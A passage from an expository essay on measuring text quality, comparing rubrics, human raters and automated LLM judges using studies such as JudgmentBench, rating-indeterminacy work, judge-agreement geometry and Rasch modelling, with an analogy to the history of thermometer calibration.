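The readers could agree on the total because other criteria outweighed the disputed ones. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the pupils' 53.4. Spelling and suitably formal language accounted for 8.2 points of this gap. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling, while the pupils averaged 5.3 out of 10. The pupils did better on creative content (4.4 out of 10, against 1.4 for the models) and natural phrasing (3.9 out of 5, against 2.7). These averages are rough because there were only six pupils' essays. The readers had learned which essays in an earlier batch were by models,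 and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it, so their guesses may have influenced the scores.

An evaluator who wanted a more reliable rubric might drop natural phrasing and creativity, because readers agree so little on them. Agreement would probably rise, but the rubric would lose three of the four criteria on which the pupils outscored the models.

### What lawyers recognised without a rubric

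Rubrics may also omit qualities that experts agree about but find hard to define. *JudgmentBench* tests this with 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience, and 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as analysing a deposition or drafting a checklist for a share purchase. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions at each of three quality levels. The prompt for each level set analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate".

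On each task, a lawyer received one document from each level. The lawyer either scored all three with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task, or chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs. The two methods alternated from task to task. Researchers then pooled about 17 lawyers' results for each task and method. They averaged the rubric scores, and converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each quality level *i* a strength θᵢ such that

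P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(θᵢ) ÷ (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

A rank correlation of 1 with the intended order means a method put all three levels in the right order, and −1 means it reversed them. The average over the 30 tasks was 0.908 for comparative judgment and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons placed the excellent level above the intermediate one in 29 tasks. Rubrics did so in 17, and random guessing would average 15. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring a document with a rubric took 4.7. When GPT-5.4 did the rating, the correlation was 0.421 for comparisons and −0.250 for rubrics.

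How much this counts against rubrics depends on what the prompts changed. Depth, judgment and nuance are qualities of a whole document, which comparison should capture, according to *JudgmentBench*, while the rubrics divide quality into separate points specific to each task. All three levels came from the same model, with the same layout instructions and extracts from the case documents. An "intermediate" memo may therefore have included most of the points on the rubric, in which case similar rubric scores would be correct. The rubric scores did cover the full range, so the problem wasn't that nearly every document earned full marks, but scores can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the three levels.

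The evidence that the levels really differed in quality has a related weakness, because part of it comes from one of the two methods being tested. An experienced lawyer found the variation realistic, but the other check was a set of comparisons, in which GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that the prompts may have left stylistic clues that readers could pick up without engaging with the law. It also notes that the prompts raised or lowered all six traits together. A real memo may be thorough but unclear, and separate criteria should be most useful for such mixed cases.

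A fairer experiment would add a second set of documents that are alike in style but differ in whether they include specific legal points. Rubrics would probably do better on those. Neither set could settle which method measures quality better, because there is no standard of legal quality independent of both methods. But the existing result shows that lawyers who judged separately tended to prefer the same level. They were responding to something in the documents that the experts' rubrics mostly left out, which could be better legal work or just greater polish.

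### Preferences that written criteria don't predict

Spangher and colleagues avoid artificial quality levels by using real choices they collected, such as conference acceptances and readers' upvotes. They compare how well three models predict these choices from a text, giving each model more information than the last.

Spangher and colleagues began by searching for criteria with four automated methods. In one, they showed a language model some texts and their outcomes, and asked it what might explain the difference in outcomes. They then turned each proposed criterion into both a program and a written instruction for an automated judge. For a software change, a program can count how many failing tests now pass. For a story, a program can only approximate the plot from features such as paragraphing, whereas a judge can apply a criterion such as "no stumbles read aloud".

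The first model predicts people's choices from the programs' results alone. The second also receives the judge's scores on the written criteria. The third receives those scores and the text itself, so it can learn patterns that nobody has put into words. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that written criteria and programs capture together is

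(AUC of the second model − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of the third model − 0.5)

For upvotes in an online forum for short stories, the second model reached 0.665 and the third 0.792. These scores are 0.165 and 0.292 above 0.5, so the second model achieved 57% of the third's gain over 0.5. Spangher and colleagues call the remaining 43% an articulability gap.

The search may simply have missed some criteria. To estimate what those would be worth, the researchers borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. If a net keeps bringing up fish that have already been tagged, few untagged fish are left. In the same way, if most proposals in the latest round of searching repeat earlier ones, few criteria remain to be found. Let μ be the proportion of proposals in the latest round that were new, and G the improvement in AUC from that round. The main part of the bound is then

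value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ ÷ (1 − μ)

This is the total that all later rounds would add if each added μ times as much as the one before. For example, if the latest round added 0.009 and 10% of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria would add at most 0.001. On the stories, the second model's AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and was levelling off at 0.668.

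The bound assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, with an allowance for rare exceptions. It also covers only criteria that this kind of search could find, so a criterion that no language model would propose could be missing no matter how often the proposals repeat.

By this measure, people can put into words at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks vary more, with gaps of up to 28% in software and 26% in mathematics. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers expected. Criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of the preference behind upvotes on one forum, but programs could check little of it.

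The gap also depends on who chooses. In fiction, written criteria left no gap for experts' best-of lists but a large one for readers' upvotes. For academic papers, the criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference behind prizes, 61% behind acceptance and 58% behind citations. Across tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people were involved in each decision.

### Other explanations of the gap

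The third model may do better because it uses cues unrelated to good writing, such as a story's topic or when its author posted it. Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues and corrected for the ones they found, which lowered the model's AUC on the stories from 0.79 towards 0.73. This cuts its lead over the written criteria to about 0.06. But to close that lead, a single missed criterion would still have to add as much as the last 136 criteria did together. Cues that the researchers didn't think of may account for some of the remaining lead.

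A weak judge could also create a gap by applying good criteria badly. The researchers estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031 on any task. That is a real concern for the stories, which have the smaller gap, because it is half of that gap. Other explanations had less support. Changing how the criteria were combined made no difference, and neither did building separate models for subfields, which should have helped if fans of different genres simply had opposite preferences. The gap was also no larger for texts that the underlying language model could have seen in its original training.

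The third model also has the advantage of learning from thousands of other texts, so it can recognise a stale idea. A judge who scores one story at a time has much less to compare it with. When two people examined texts with large gaps, they noticed clear writing, a twist at the end, and novelty. These qualities can therefore be put into words, even if the automated judge couldn't use those words to predict what readers would choose. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap measures tacit knowledge, which is what people know but can't state.

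The gap concerns only preferences that people share, since the study counts personal taste as noise. Part of what a precise rubric leaves out therefore appears to be a standard that a group shares but has not written down, rather than merely personal taste. That standard may not be a good one, since upvotes and citations also follow fashion.

Choosing texts by written criteria can miss some of this shared preference. Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts from which people had picked a winner, such as the answers to one question. In 13 of 16 tasks, the third model chose the winner more often than the second did. When the two models chose different stories, the third model chose the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the second did. For citations of academic papers, the ratio was 4.4.

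They then tested generated text by collecting 18 responses to each prompt from three language models, along with real human ones, and having the second and third models rank them. On average, the third model's favourite was at about the 70th percentile of the second's ranking, while the second's favourite was only at about the 60th percentile of the third's. Selecting by stated criteria therefore lost more on unstated preference than selecting by unstated preference lost on the stated criteria. However, no people judged these texts, and the design partly guarantees the result, because the third model receives the criterion scores while the second never sees the text. The researchers also did not train a language model on written criteria to see whether its writing loses the unstated qualities.

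### Criteria that change during marking

Raters often discover what a rubric lacks only when they start to use it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading the outputs leads them to revise the criteria. The Korean readers likewise wrote their rubric after reading and discussing 30 essays. They added two criteria for creativity, worth 20 points, to the official framework they had started from, but then agreed poorly about both.

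Later work has made revising the criteria part of the method. *JudgmentBench* cites several systems that derive criteria from people's comparisons, in one case while a model is being trained. The search by Spangher and colleagues shows a language model the texts that the current criteria misjudge and asks it for better criteria. On the short stories, this had almost stopped helping by the time there were 144 criteria.

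Revising a rubric makes scores harder to compare. If a hospital adds a criterion about allergies after marking 200 discharge letters, it has to mark those letters again before it can compare them with later ones. The reason for the revision also matters. A rater who adds allergies because a letter omitted one has noticed something that the letter's purpose always required, but a rater who starts rewarding wryness after reading a dozen wry short stories may have picked up a new taste. An evaluator could test for this by having two groups of raters read different stories before they write their rubrics, then checking whether both groups arrive at the same criteria.

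## What agreement shows about an automated judge

Once evaluators have chosen their criteria, they usually leave the scoring to an automated judge, because paying people to read thousands of texts is slow and expensive. Most of them decide whether to trust the judge by comparing its scores with people's.

### Matching the gold label

Evaluators usually validate an automated judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Several people rate each text in a test set, and the evaluator combines their ratings into one gold label per text, usually by majority vote. The judge then rates the same texts, and the evaluator counts how many gold labels it matches. For example, a judge that rates whether discharge letters are clear and matches 430 of 500 gold labels has an accuracy of 86%.

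How much the 86% agreement shows depends on how a wrong label could be corrected. Anyone can check whether a letter states the dose of every drug on a list by looking at the list, but an evaluator who wants to check whether the letter is clear can only ask more raters. For clarity, then, a match shows that the judge predicted what most of a few people said. On the view that a specified group sets the score, predicting the majority is a reasonable goal as long as the raters come from that group. The sceptic thinks it is the wrong goal, because a judge can match every majority and still be wrong about each reader who dissents.

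Some evaluators also drop the texts on which raters disagreed, because those texts have no clear label. This can raise a judge's measured accuracy even if the judge is no better. Suppose three readers vote on each of 100 pairs of stories. On 60 of the pairs, 90% of all readers would prefer the same story, and on the other 40, readers overall are evenly split. A judge always picks the popular story in the first group and guesses in the second. If the majority vote is the gold label for every pair, the judge matches about 78% of the labels. If the evaluator keeps only the pairs with a unanimous vote, the same judge matches about 91%.

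About 54 pairs pass this filter, and ten of them are evenly split pairs on which three readers happened to agree. The 91% therefore measures the judge on pairs chosen for agreement, which is a fair test of whether it can recognise clear differences. But the filter removes most of the close pairs, which are mainly what a developer comparing two good models needs to judge.

### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

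*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where a single rater may find two answers reasonable because the text lacks context or the question doesn't fully define its terms. Perspectivists mostly study differences between people, but this doubt can exist within one person, and every rater can have it at once.

Most rating tasks use forced choice, which means the rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask the rater for a response set, which contains every option that could reasonably apply. The possible response sets for a yes-or-no question are Yes alone, No alone, and both.

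Suppose 100 raters read the drug-trial summary and all think that Yes and No are both reasonable answers to "Is the tone reassuring?" When they have to choose, 70 tick Yes and 30 tick No, so the gold label is Yes. A judge that answers No is marked wrong, although all 100 raters consider No reasonable.

The same votes could come from raters with quite different opinions. If *a* is the share of raters who accept only Yes, *c* the share who accept both, and *f* the share of this undecided group who tick Yes when forced, then

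share ticking Yes = a + c × f

Forced choice reveals only the left-hand side. The table shows three groups of raters who would all produce a vote of 70 to 30.

| | Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Undecided raters who tick Yes | Total who accept No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Group 2 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – | 30% |
| Group 3 | 55% | 15% | 30% | 50% | 45% |

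A judge that answers No contradicts nobody in the first group but 70% of the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that votes reveal the response sets only when there is an option for each possible set. A yes-or-no question meets this condition if it has a "Maybe" option and raters know to use it when both answers are reasonable. "Maybe" differs from "cannot assess", which is for raters who lack the evidence to answer.

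Forced choice distorts validation most when people and models resolve ambiguous cases differently. Suppose a forum wants to hide every comment that could reasonably count as toxic. When people can see a comment either way, they mostly choose "not toxic". One model detects the same ambiguity but chooses "toxic", so it often misses the gold label. Another model never detects the toxic reading and chooses "not toxic", which usually matches the gold label. The usual validation favours the second model, even though the forum needs the first. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the judge should decide how to treat ambiguous cases. A children's forum might decide differently from a newspaper's comment section.

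Their own measure takes the difference between how often people and the judge accept each option, squares it, and adds the squares. In the first group above, everyone accepts both answers, so a judge that always accepts both has an error of 0, even if it would say No when forced to choose. A judge that accepts only Yes has an error of 1, although it would match the gold label.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues picked the judge that scored best on each measure of agreement. They then tested how well each chosen judge could decide which outputs to filter out and estimate how many outputs have some property, such as fluency. The judges picked by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight models, the model that was best at filtering on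 a toxicity task ranked second to last by forced choice.

The models differed in how they labeled doubtful cases. When a model had labeled a summary "not fluent", the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

The experiments are weakest in their human data, which contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model people's response sets. They assumed various chances that a person who ticked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had found for the models. When this chance was low, forced choice did much less harm if the measure compared the full split of votes instead of the majority. That measure did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed chance reached about 20 to 30%. The experiments also used response sets to define success at the jobs, which favored measures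 based on them.

The 31% is therefore the largest loss under these assumptions for a user who cares about every reasonable answer. To find the loss in a real task, an evaluator would have to ask people which answers they accept, but might not need to ask about every item. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items and estimating the rest worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

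### Judges that agree with one another

An evaluator who has few human ratings may run several automated judges and trust the scores on which they agree. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that agree with each other also agree with people. They studied 42 judges on two benchmarks in Indian languages. Fifteen were ordinary language models, and the rest were variants given extra training or examples.

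The main comparison uses 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Five of the models and three human raters scored each answer. The table shows the average correlation between two models, between a model and a person, and between two people.

| Rubric | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
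| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |

Task quality covers requirements that a rater can verify, and Mukherjee and colleagues treat the other two rubrics as subjective. On linguistic acceptability, the automated judges agreed with one another as much as the human raters did, but the judges and the humans agreed much less with each other. No one could detect this gap from the judges' scores alone.

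Noise in individual scores cannot explain the gap. If each rater's score combines a view shared by their group with independent errors, we can estimate how closely the two shared views match:

correlation between shared views = r(judge, person) ÷ √(r(judge, judge) × r(person, person))

This gives 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability. Even with all individual errors removed, the judges' collective ratings of linguistic acceptability would differ considerably from the people's.

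Mukherjee and colleagues call this a shared blind spot, but whether the models or the people have it depends on the question. If a panel of models regularly disagrees with Hindi speakers about what is acceptable Hindi, the models are wrong, because the speakers' usage is the standard. Whether an answer contains a hallucinated fact, however, doesn't depend on what raters think. The models may have known facts that the people didn't, or the other way round, and only a reliable source could settle which.

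### Why more judges are not enough

Comparing a judge with the average of several people's ratings can make the judge look better than it is. Some individual errors cancel out in an average, so almost any useful score correlates better with the average than with one person's ratings. On task quality, a judge's correlation rises from 0.418 with one rater to 0.519 with the average of three. The correlation between two people is 0.474, so the judge appears better than a person only when it is compared with the average.

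Mukherjee and colleagues therefore hold out one of the three raters and compare both the judge and the held-out rater with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, and the cosine of an angle is the correlation. Converted to correlations, the figures are:

| Correlation with the average of two raters | One judge | Average of five judges | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
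| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Adding judges helps at first. On task quality, the average of two judges is slightly closer to the raters than one person is. On the other rubrics, five judges are still further from the raters than one person is, and Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no number of similar judges would match one person.

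That estimate is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that the benefit of each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor, but under the usual formula for averaging independent errors, the benefit shrinks more slowly. Fitting that formula to the same figures suggests that about ten judges would match one person on hallucinations, and that a very large panel would roughly match one person on linguistic acceptability.

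A single person is a low standard, though. For linguistic acceptability, the formula gives a limit of about 0.44 for a huge panel of judges and about 0.73 for a huge panel of people. Adding judges brings the average closer to what the judges have in common, just as asking more people about Edgeworth's banknotes would have given a more stable wrong answer.

Picking judges from different companies may not solve the problem. On the second benchmark, which covers health advice, the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. Fine-tuning three models on human ratings helped only a little there. It widened their range of scores from about a third of the range people used to slightly more than that range, but raised their correlation with people only from 0.08 to 0.13. One model reached 0.18 when each request included examples that people had rated.

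These low correlations may partly reflect noisy human ratings. The health benchmark pools 15 annotators without recording who gave which rating, so nobody can tell how well they agreed. The first benchmark's results are firmer, but they vary by language. Judges agreed with one another more than with people, by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu. The claim that judges do better on verifiable questions is also based on a single rubric, although the pattern held in all three subject areas.

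### Changes that a judge should notice

An automated judge can match people's scores without responding to what those scores are supposed to measure. For example, it may reward length when the better texts happen to be longer. An evaluator can check for this by editing a text and seeing whether the verdict changes. This tests the causal condition that Borsboom and colleagues set for a valid measure.

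Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran such a test on one construct, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. If a trial supports the sentence "The drug may lower mortality in patients over 60", then replacing "may lower" with "lowers" makes the claim too strong, and replacing "patients over 60" with "all patients" makes it too broad. Moving "in patients over 60" to the start of the sentence changes neither its strength nor its scope.

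They use two measures:

- Invariance is the share of edits that keep the construct after which the judge's verdict stays the same.
- Sensitivity is the share of edits that change the construct after which the judge's verdict changes.

An automated judge needs both invariance and sensitivity. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is perfectly invariant but has no sensitivity, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the opposite problem. Averaging the two measures would give both useless instruments the same score.

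Language models wrote and screened the edits, and three human annotators then judged their effect. The annotators saw both versions without knowing which one had been edited, and said whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. Any two of them gave the same answer about 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept the edits for which most annotators confirmed the intended effect, which left 246 changes to the construct and 96 harmless edits.

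Seven judges from other model families then graded the claims, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn grades into verdicts. A stricter cut-off makes a judge change its verdict less often after both kinds of edit, so a judge could look more sensitive just because its cut-off was loose. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose cut-offs at which each judge kept at least 90% of its verdicts after harmless edits, which they call matched invariance.

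At these settings, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319, meaning that judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the harmless edits and 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They responded to changes in the construct almost six times as often as to changes in wording or layout, but they still missed about two-thirds of the changes they should have noticed.

Judges detected edits that made a claim broader more often than edits that made it stronger (38% against 26%). They detected 44.5% of the edits that broadened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". A judge of medical summaries could therefore give the same verdict to "may lower mortality" and "lowers mortality".

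The judges also differed greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 56% of the changes, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. But when the judges graded the same material again, Llama 4 Scout had an agreement of 0.97 with its earlier grades, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had only 0.41. A developer who chose between these two by consistency would therefore pick the one that detected far fewer changes.

The high invariance figure, 0.945, comes only from changes to format, formality and word order. Chen and colleagues had also planned to test padding and added detail, but their three annotators disagreed too often about whether those edits left the claim unchanged. One thought that describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. So the figure doesn't show that judges are free of length bias, one of their best-known biases.

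Keeping only edits with a clear human verdict strengthens the finding about sensitivity, because most annotators could see the changes that the judges missed. However, the annotators saw the two versions side by side, and people who graded each version separately might also miss some changes. Testing people that way would show how far 0.319 is below human performance. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, so larger ones may do better. The test also covers only one construct.

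### Labels that can be matched without reading for quality

A judge that misses so many changes could still do well in the usual validation, because superficial features often predict the gold labels. Chen and colleagues trained a simple model on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting, short letter sequences and the number of hedging words. They tested it on pairs of responses from four public datasets that researchers use to validate judges, and it picked the preferred response in 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

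RewardBench, one of these datasets, was designed to stop judges from succeeding by preferring longer responses, but a rule that always picks the shorter response is right in 59.7% of its pairs. The surface model did worst on RM-Bench, where it scored 54.7%. RM-Bench combines each pair with three levels of style so that style reveals less about which response is better.

The surface model's best result was 67.4%, on the human votes in MT-Bench. At that rate, it would match about 674 of 1,000 such votes and miss 326. Two judges could have the same accuracy on these votes, matching 750 each, but differ in which ones they match. Suppose the first matches all 674 votes that the surface model gets right but only 76 of the others (23%), and the second matches about 75% of each group. The first may be relying on little more than surface features, while the second also succeeds where those features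 mislead.

An evaluator could therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs that a surface model gets wrong. Low accuracy on those pairs would be a warning that the judge may rely on surface features, but it wouldn't prove that the judge's choices are unrelated to quality, because surface features can themselves be related to quality. A longer answer may be better because it covers a side effect that the shorter one omits, and headings may help a reader find the dose. Some of the pairs that the surface model gets wrong may also be mislabeled.

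### Whether people are a better standard

Defenders of automated judges can reply that human agreement has the same weaknesses. The surface model did better on the human votes in MT-Bench than on the three datasets whose labels came from how the pairs were built. Chen and colleagues accept that people's preferences on this task may be based largely on length. If so, a judge would be scored as more accurate for rewarding length than for correctly ignoring it.

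People don't agree especially well either. On the questions about health, finance and everyday life, two raters' scores correlated at only 0.36 to 0.47. When people do agree, they may have learned the same rules or share the same prejudice, as trained writers may when they judge fiction. An evaluator who refuses to infer quality from agreement among automated judges therefore needs a further reason to infer it from agreement among human raters.

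This reply is right about questions that can be settled without relying on raters, such as whether the drug lowered mortality. If an automated judge finds an error that most raters missed, its assessment of accuracy is better than the gold label.

Human ratings have a special standing on questions about readers themselves, because people will use the text, not because people are more reliable raters. A discharge letter has to be clear to the doctor who receives it, so the doctor's confusion is evidence about the letter in a way that a model's low score is not. Similarly, a preference for short paragraphs is a reason to write them if the intended readers share it, but not if only models share it and the readers will be people.

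### Where judges match people

Automated judges agree most closely with people when they have something definite to check. In the HealthBench studies, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about whether a response met a written criterion roughly as well as physicians agreed with one another. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a source of evidence helps. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, compares automated judges with expert labels on several kinds of long text.

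In one task, the judge reads a long piece of reasoning and decides, with or without a reference answer, whether the final answer is correct. In another, it chooses between two pieces of creative writing. The table gives the accuracy of five judges working without a rubric.

| Judge | Final answer, unaided | Final answer, with reference | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
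| Qwen3-Max | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

When given a reference answer, even the oldest and weakest of these models was right 80% of the time. The model only had to decide whether two answers matched, which is easier than deciding whether an answer is true. An accuracy of 80% on this task is therefore no evidence that a judge could solve the problems itself.

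The same five judges did only slightly better than guessing on creative writing. Giving them a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 0.53 to 0.57 but left the other judges' accuracy almost unchanged. Rubrics helped much more with one set of research reports, where GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.71. But when the task was to rank scientific surveys by content, the rubric lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.20. A judge validated on one kind of text therefore needs to be validated again before it is used on another.

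The creative-writing pairs come from WritingPreferenceBench, which concentrates on qualities such as style and emotional effect. An accuracy of 0.59 on such pairs should be compared with how often two readers pick the same text, rather than with a perfect score. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study of literary imitations, lay judges agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance, and experts agreed much more. Those texts were different, so we can't infer from the figures how a person would have scored on these pairs. But the figures suggest that an automated judge could predict an ordinary reader's choices as well as another ordinary reader could, and still fall well short of how well one expert predicts another.

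## Using an automated judge as a measuring instrument

Even if an evaluator knows how well a judge predicts readers' choices, it isn't obvious what they can conclude about a text from a single score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's reading, which is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display, from a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object, such as that it weighs 20 grams, give or take 1. The judge's 7 for the drug-trial summary is only a reading, not yet a claim about the summary.

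To use an automated judge's score as a measurement, an evaluator needs a definition of the quality being measured and a scale on which a 7 means the same for every text. The judge also needs calibration, a known margin of error, and stability over time. Calibration is the hardest to obtain because it seems to require texts whose correct scores we already know, just as the first thermometer makers seemed to need temperatures they already knew.

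### Calibrating thermometers without known temperatures

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how people came to trust instruments for measuring temperature. According to NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, people started from their own sense of hot and cold, and trusted the first instruments, called thermoscopes, because these mostly agreed with touch. A thermoscope has no numbers and shows only which of two things is hotter, but once people trusted it, they could use it to correct their sense of touch. For example, if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that the water is the same temperature throughout.

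A numerical temperature scale also needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early candidates included melting butter and the air in the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Boiling water worked better, but its temperature also varied. The natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Steam at a standard pressure gave a steadier reference. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, quotes Chang's conclusion that fixed points "must be manufactured" when nature supplies no reliable ones.

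Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water could all read 0 in ice and 100 in boiling water but differ between these fixed points. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. Nobody could tell which was right without already knowing the true temperature.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tried an easier test by checking whether thermometers of the same type still agreed after he changed something that shouldn't matter. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made from different glass were 6.5 degrees apart. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This was a good reason to distrust mercury at high temperatures, though it didn't prove that air thermometers were right. According to the NYU notes, the test assumes that a thing has only one temperature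 at a time, which Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove.

Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". People begin with a standard they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first.

### Where the comparison with text holds

*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) uses this history as a model for improving AI evaluation, and much of it applies to automated judges. Readers' verdicts can serve as the initial check, as touch did for early thermometers. Once a judge agrees with readers about clear cases, evaluators can use it to correct a reader who was tired or overlooked a swapped result. They can also create fixed points, for instance by planting exactly two wrong doses in a discharge letter. Like Regnault, they can test the instrument's consistency, in this case by rewording the judge's instructions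 without changing the meaning and checking whether the scores change.

The comparison is weaker where Regnault assumed that a bath has a single true temperature. If two thermometers give different readings for the same bath, at least one is wrong, but realists and sceptics dispute whether the same holds for two careful readers who judge a story differently. Regnault's test also could not have chosen between two types of thermometer that were each consistent but gave different readings. Automated judges and people may be in that position, since each group can share a view that the other doesn't.

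Physicists also found support for temperature outside thermometry by connecting it to pressure and energy, and instruments that worked on different principles gave similar values for the freezing point of mercury. Counts of wrong prescriptions can provide some similar support for scores given to discharge letters, but much less outside evidence is available for scores given to short stories.

We can also doubt that text quality is a quantity. The psychologist Joel Michell argues that some human attributes have an order but are not quantities, so better instruments could never give them a numerical scale. Larroulet Philippi replies in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that Michell's argument gives those who hope to measure such attributes no good reason to give up, although they still have to show that such measurement is possible. If text quality has only an order,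 we can say that an 8 is better than a 6, but not that the difference equals that between a 6 and a 4, so averaging the scores would be hard to justify.

Even ranking texts in a single order of quality may not be possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that concepts such as the quality of PhD programmes have too many aspects to fit one scale without losing meaning, and recommend several measures chosen to suit the purpose. "Overall quality" seems to be such a concept, since it has to cover faults as different as a missing dose in one letter and difficult language in another.

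### The many-facet Rasch model

An evaluator who does want one scale can use the many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational measurement. It places texts, rubric items and raters on the same scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to language models. For two neighbouring categories, such as a 3 and a 4, the model is

log(P(higher) ÷ P(lower)) = quality of text − difficulty of item − severity of rater − threshold

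The left-hand side is the log odds that the rater chooses the higher category rather than the lower. The threshold is how hard it is to move up from one category to the next, and it is the same for every text and rater.

If a text has a quality of 1 and everything else is 0, the log odds are 1, so the odds are e¹, or about 2.72 to 1, and the probability of the higher category is 2.72 ÷ 3.72 = 0.73. A rater with a severity of 1 lowers the log odds to 0 and the probability to 0.50. For an excellent text with a quality of 3, the same severity lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.88. Severity lowers the log odds of every text by the same amount, but it changes the probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1.

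The model can distinguish a rater's harshness from a text's poor quality only if the raters score some of the same texts. If one judge scores all the letters from one hospital and another judge scores all those from another, a low average could mean bad letters or a harsh judge. If both judges also scored a few of the same letters, the model could distinguish between these explanations.

This version of the model has no term for rater-specific judgment, so rater C, who ranked four texts in the opposite order to raters A and B, would fit it poorly. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that the Rasch tradition treats a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct, and does not adjust the model to suit the data. A sceptic can accept that the poor fit is informative but deny that C has done anything wrong.

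### A good fit does not identify the construct

A good fit supports the claim that the scores lie on a common scale. It doesn't show what the scale measures, because judges that rewarded only length could fit the model just as well.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found a real example of two well-fitting scales that differ. They fitted the model to scores for 1,600 machine-written news summaries, once using scores from eight human raters and once using scores from 17 small language models. Both fits passed the usual checks, and the estimated reliability of the summaries' quality values was 0.86 for the human raters and 0.95 for the language models. But the two sets of quality values correlated at only 0.37. Correcting for their unreliability raises this to about 0.41, so noise explains little of the gap.

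The choice of raters explains more. Five of the eight people in the first comparison were crowd workers. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69. Each panel had produced a usable scale, but checking the fit could not show that the experts' scale was closer to the larger models'.

### Scales set by models and by people

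Sachdeva and Boudol compared scales in more detail, using social media comments written by people. For each of 5,990 comments, nine language models answered ten questions, ranging from whether the comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol built one scale of hatefulness from the models' answers and another from the answers of 11,143 people.

The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but they diverged on the most serious questions. The models had a much higher threshold of hatefulness than people for judging that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. A step near the top therefore meant something different on each scale.

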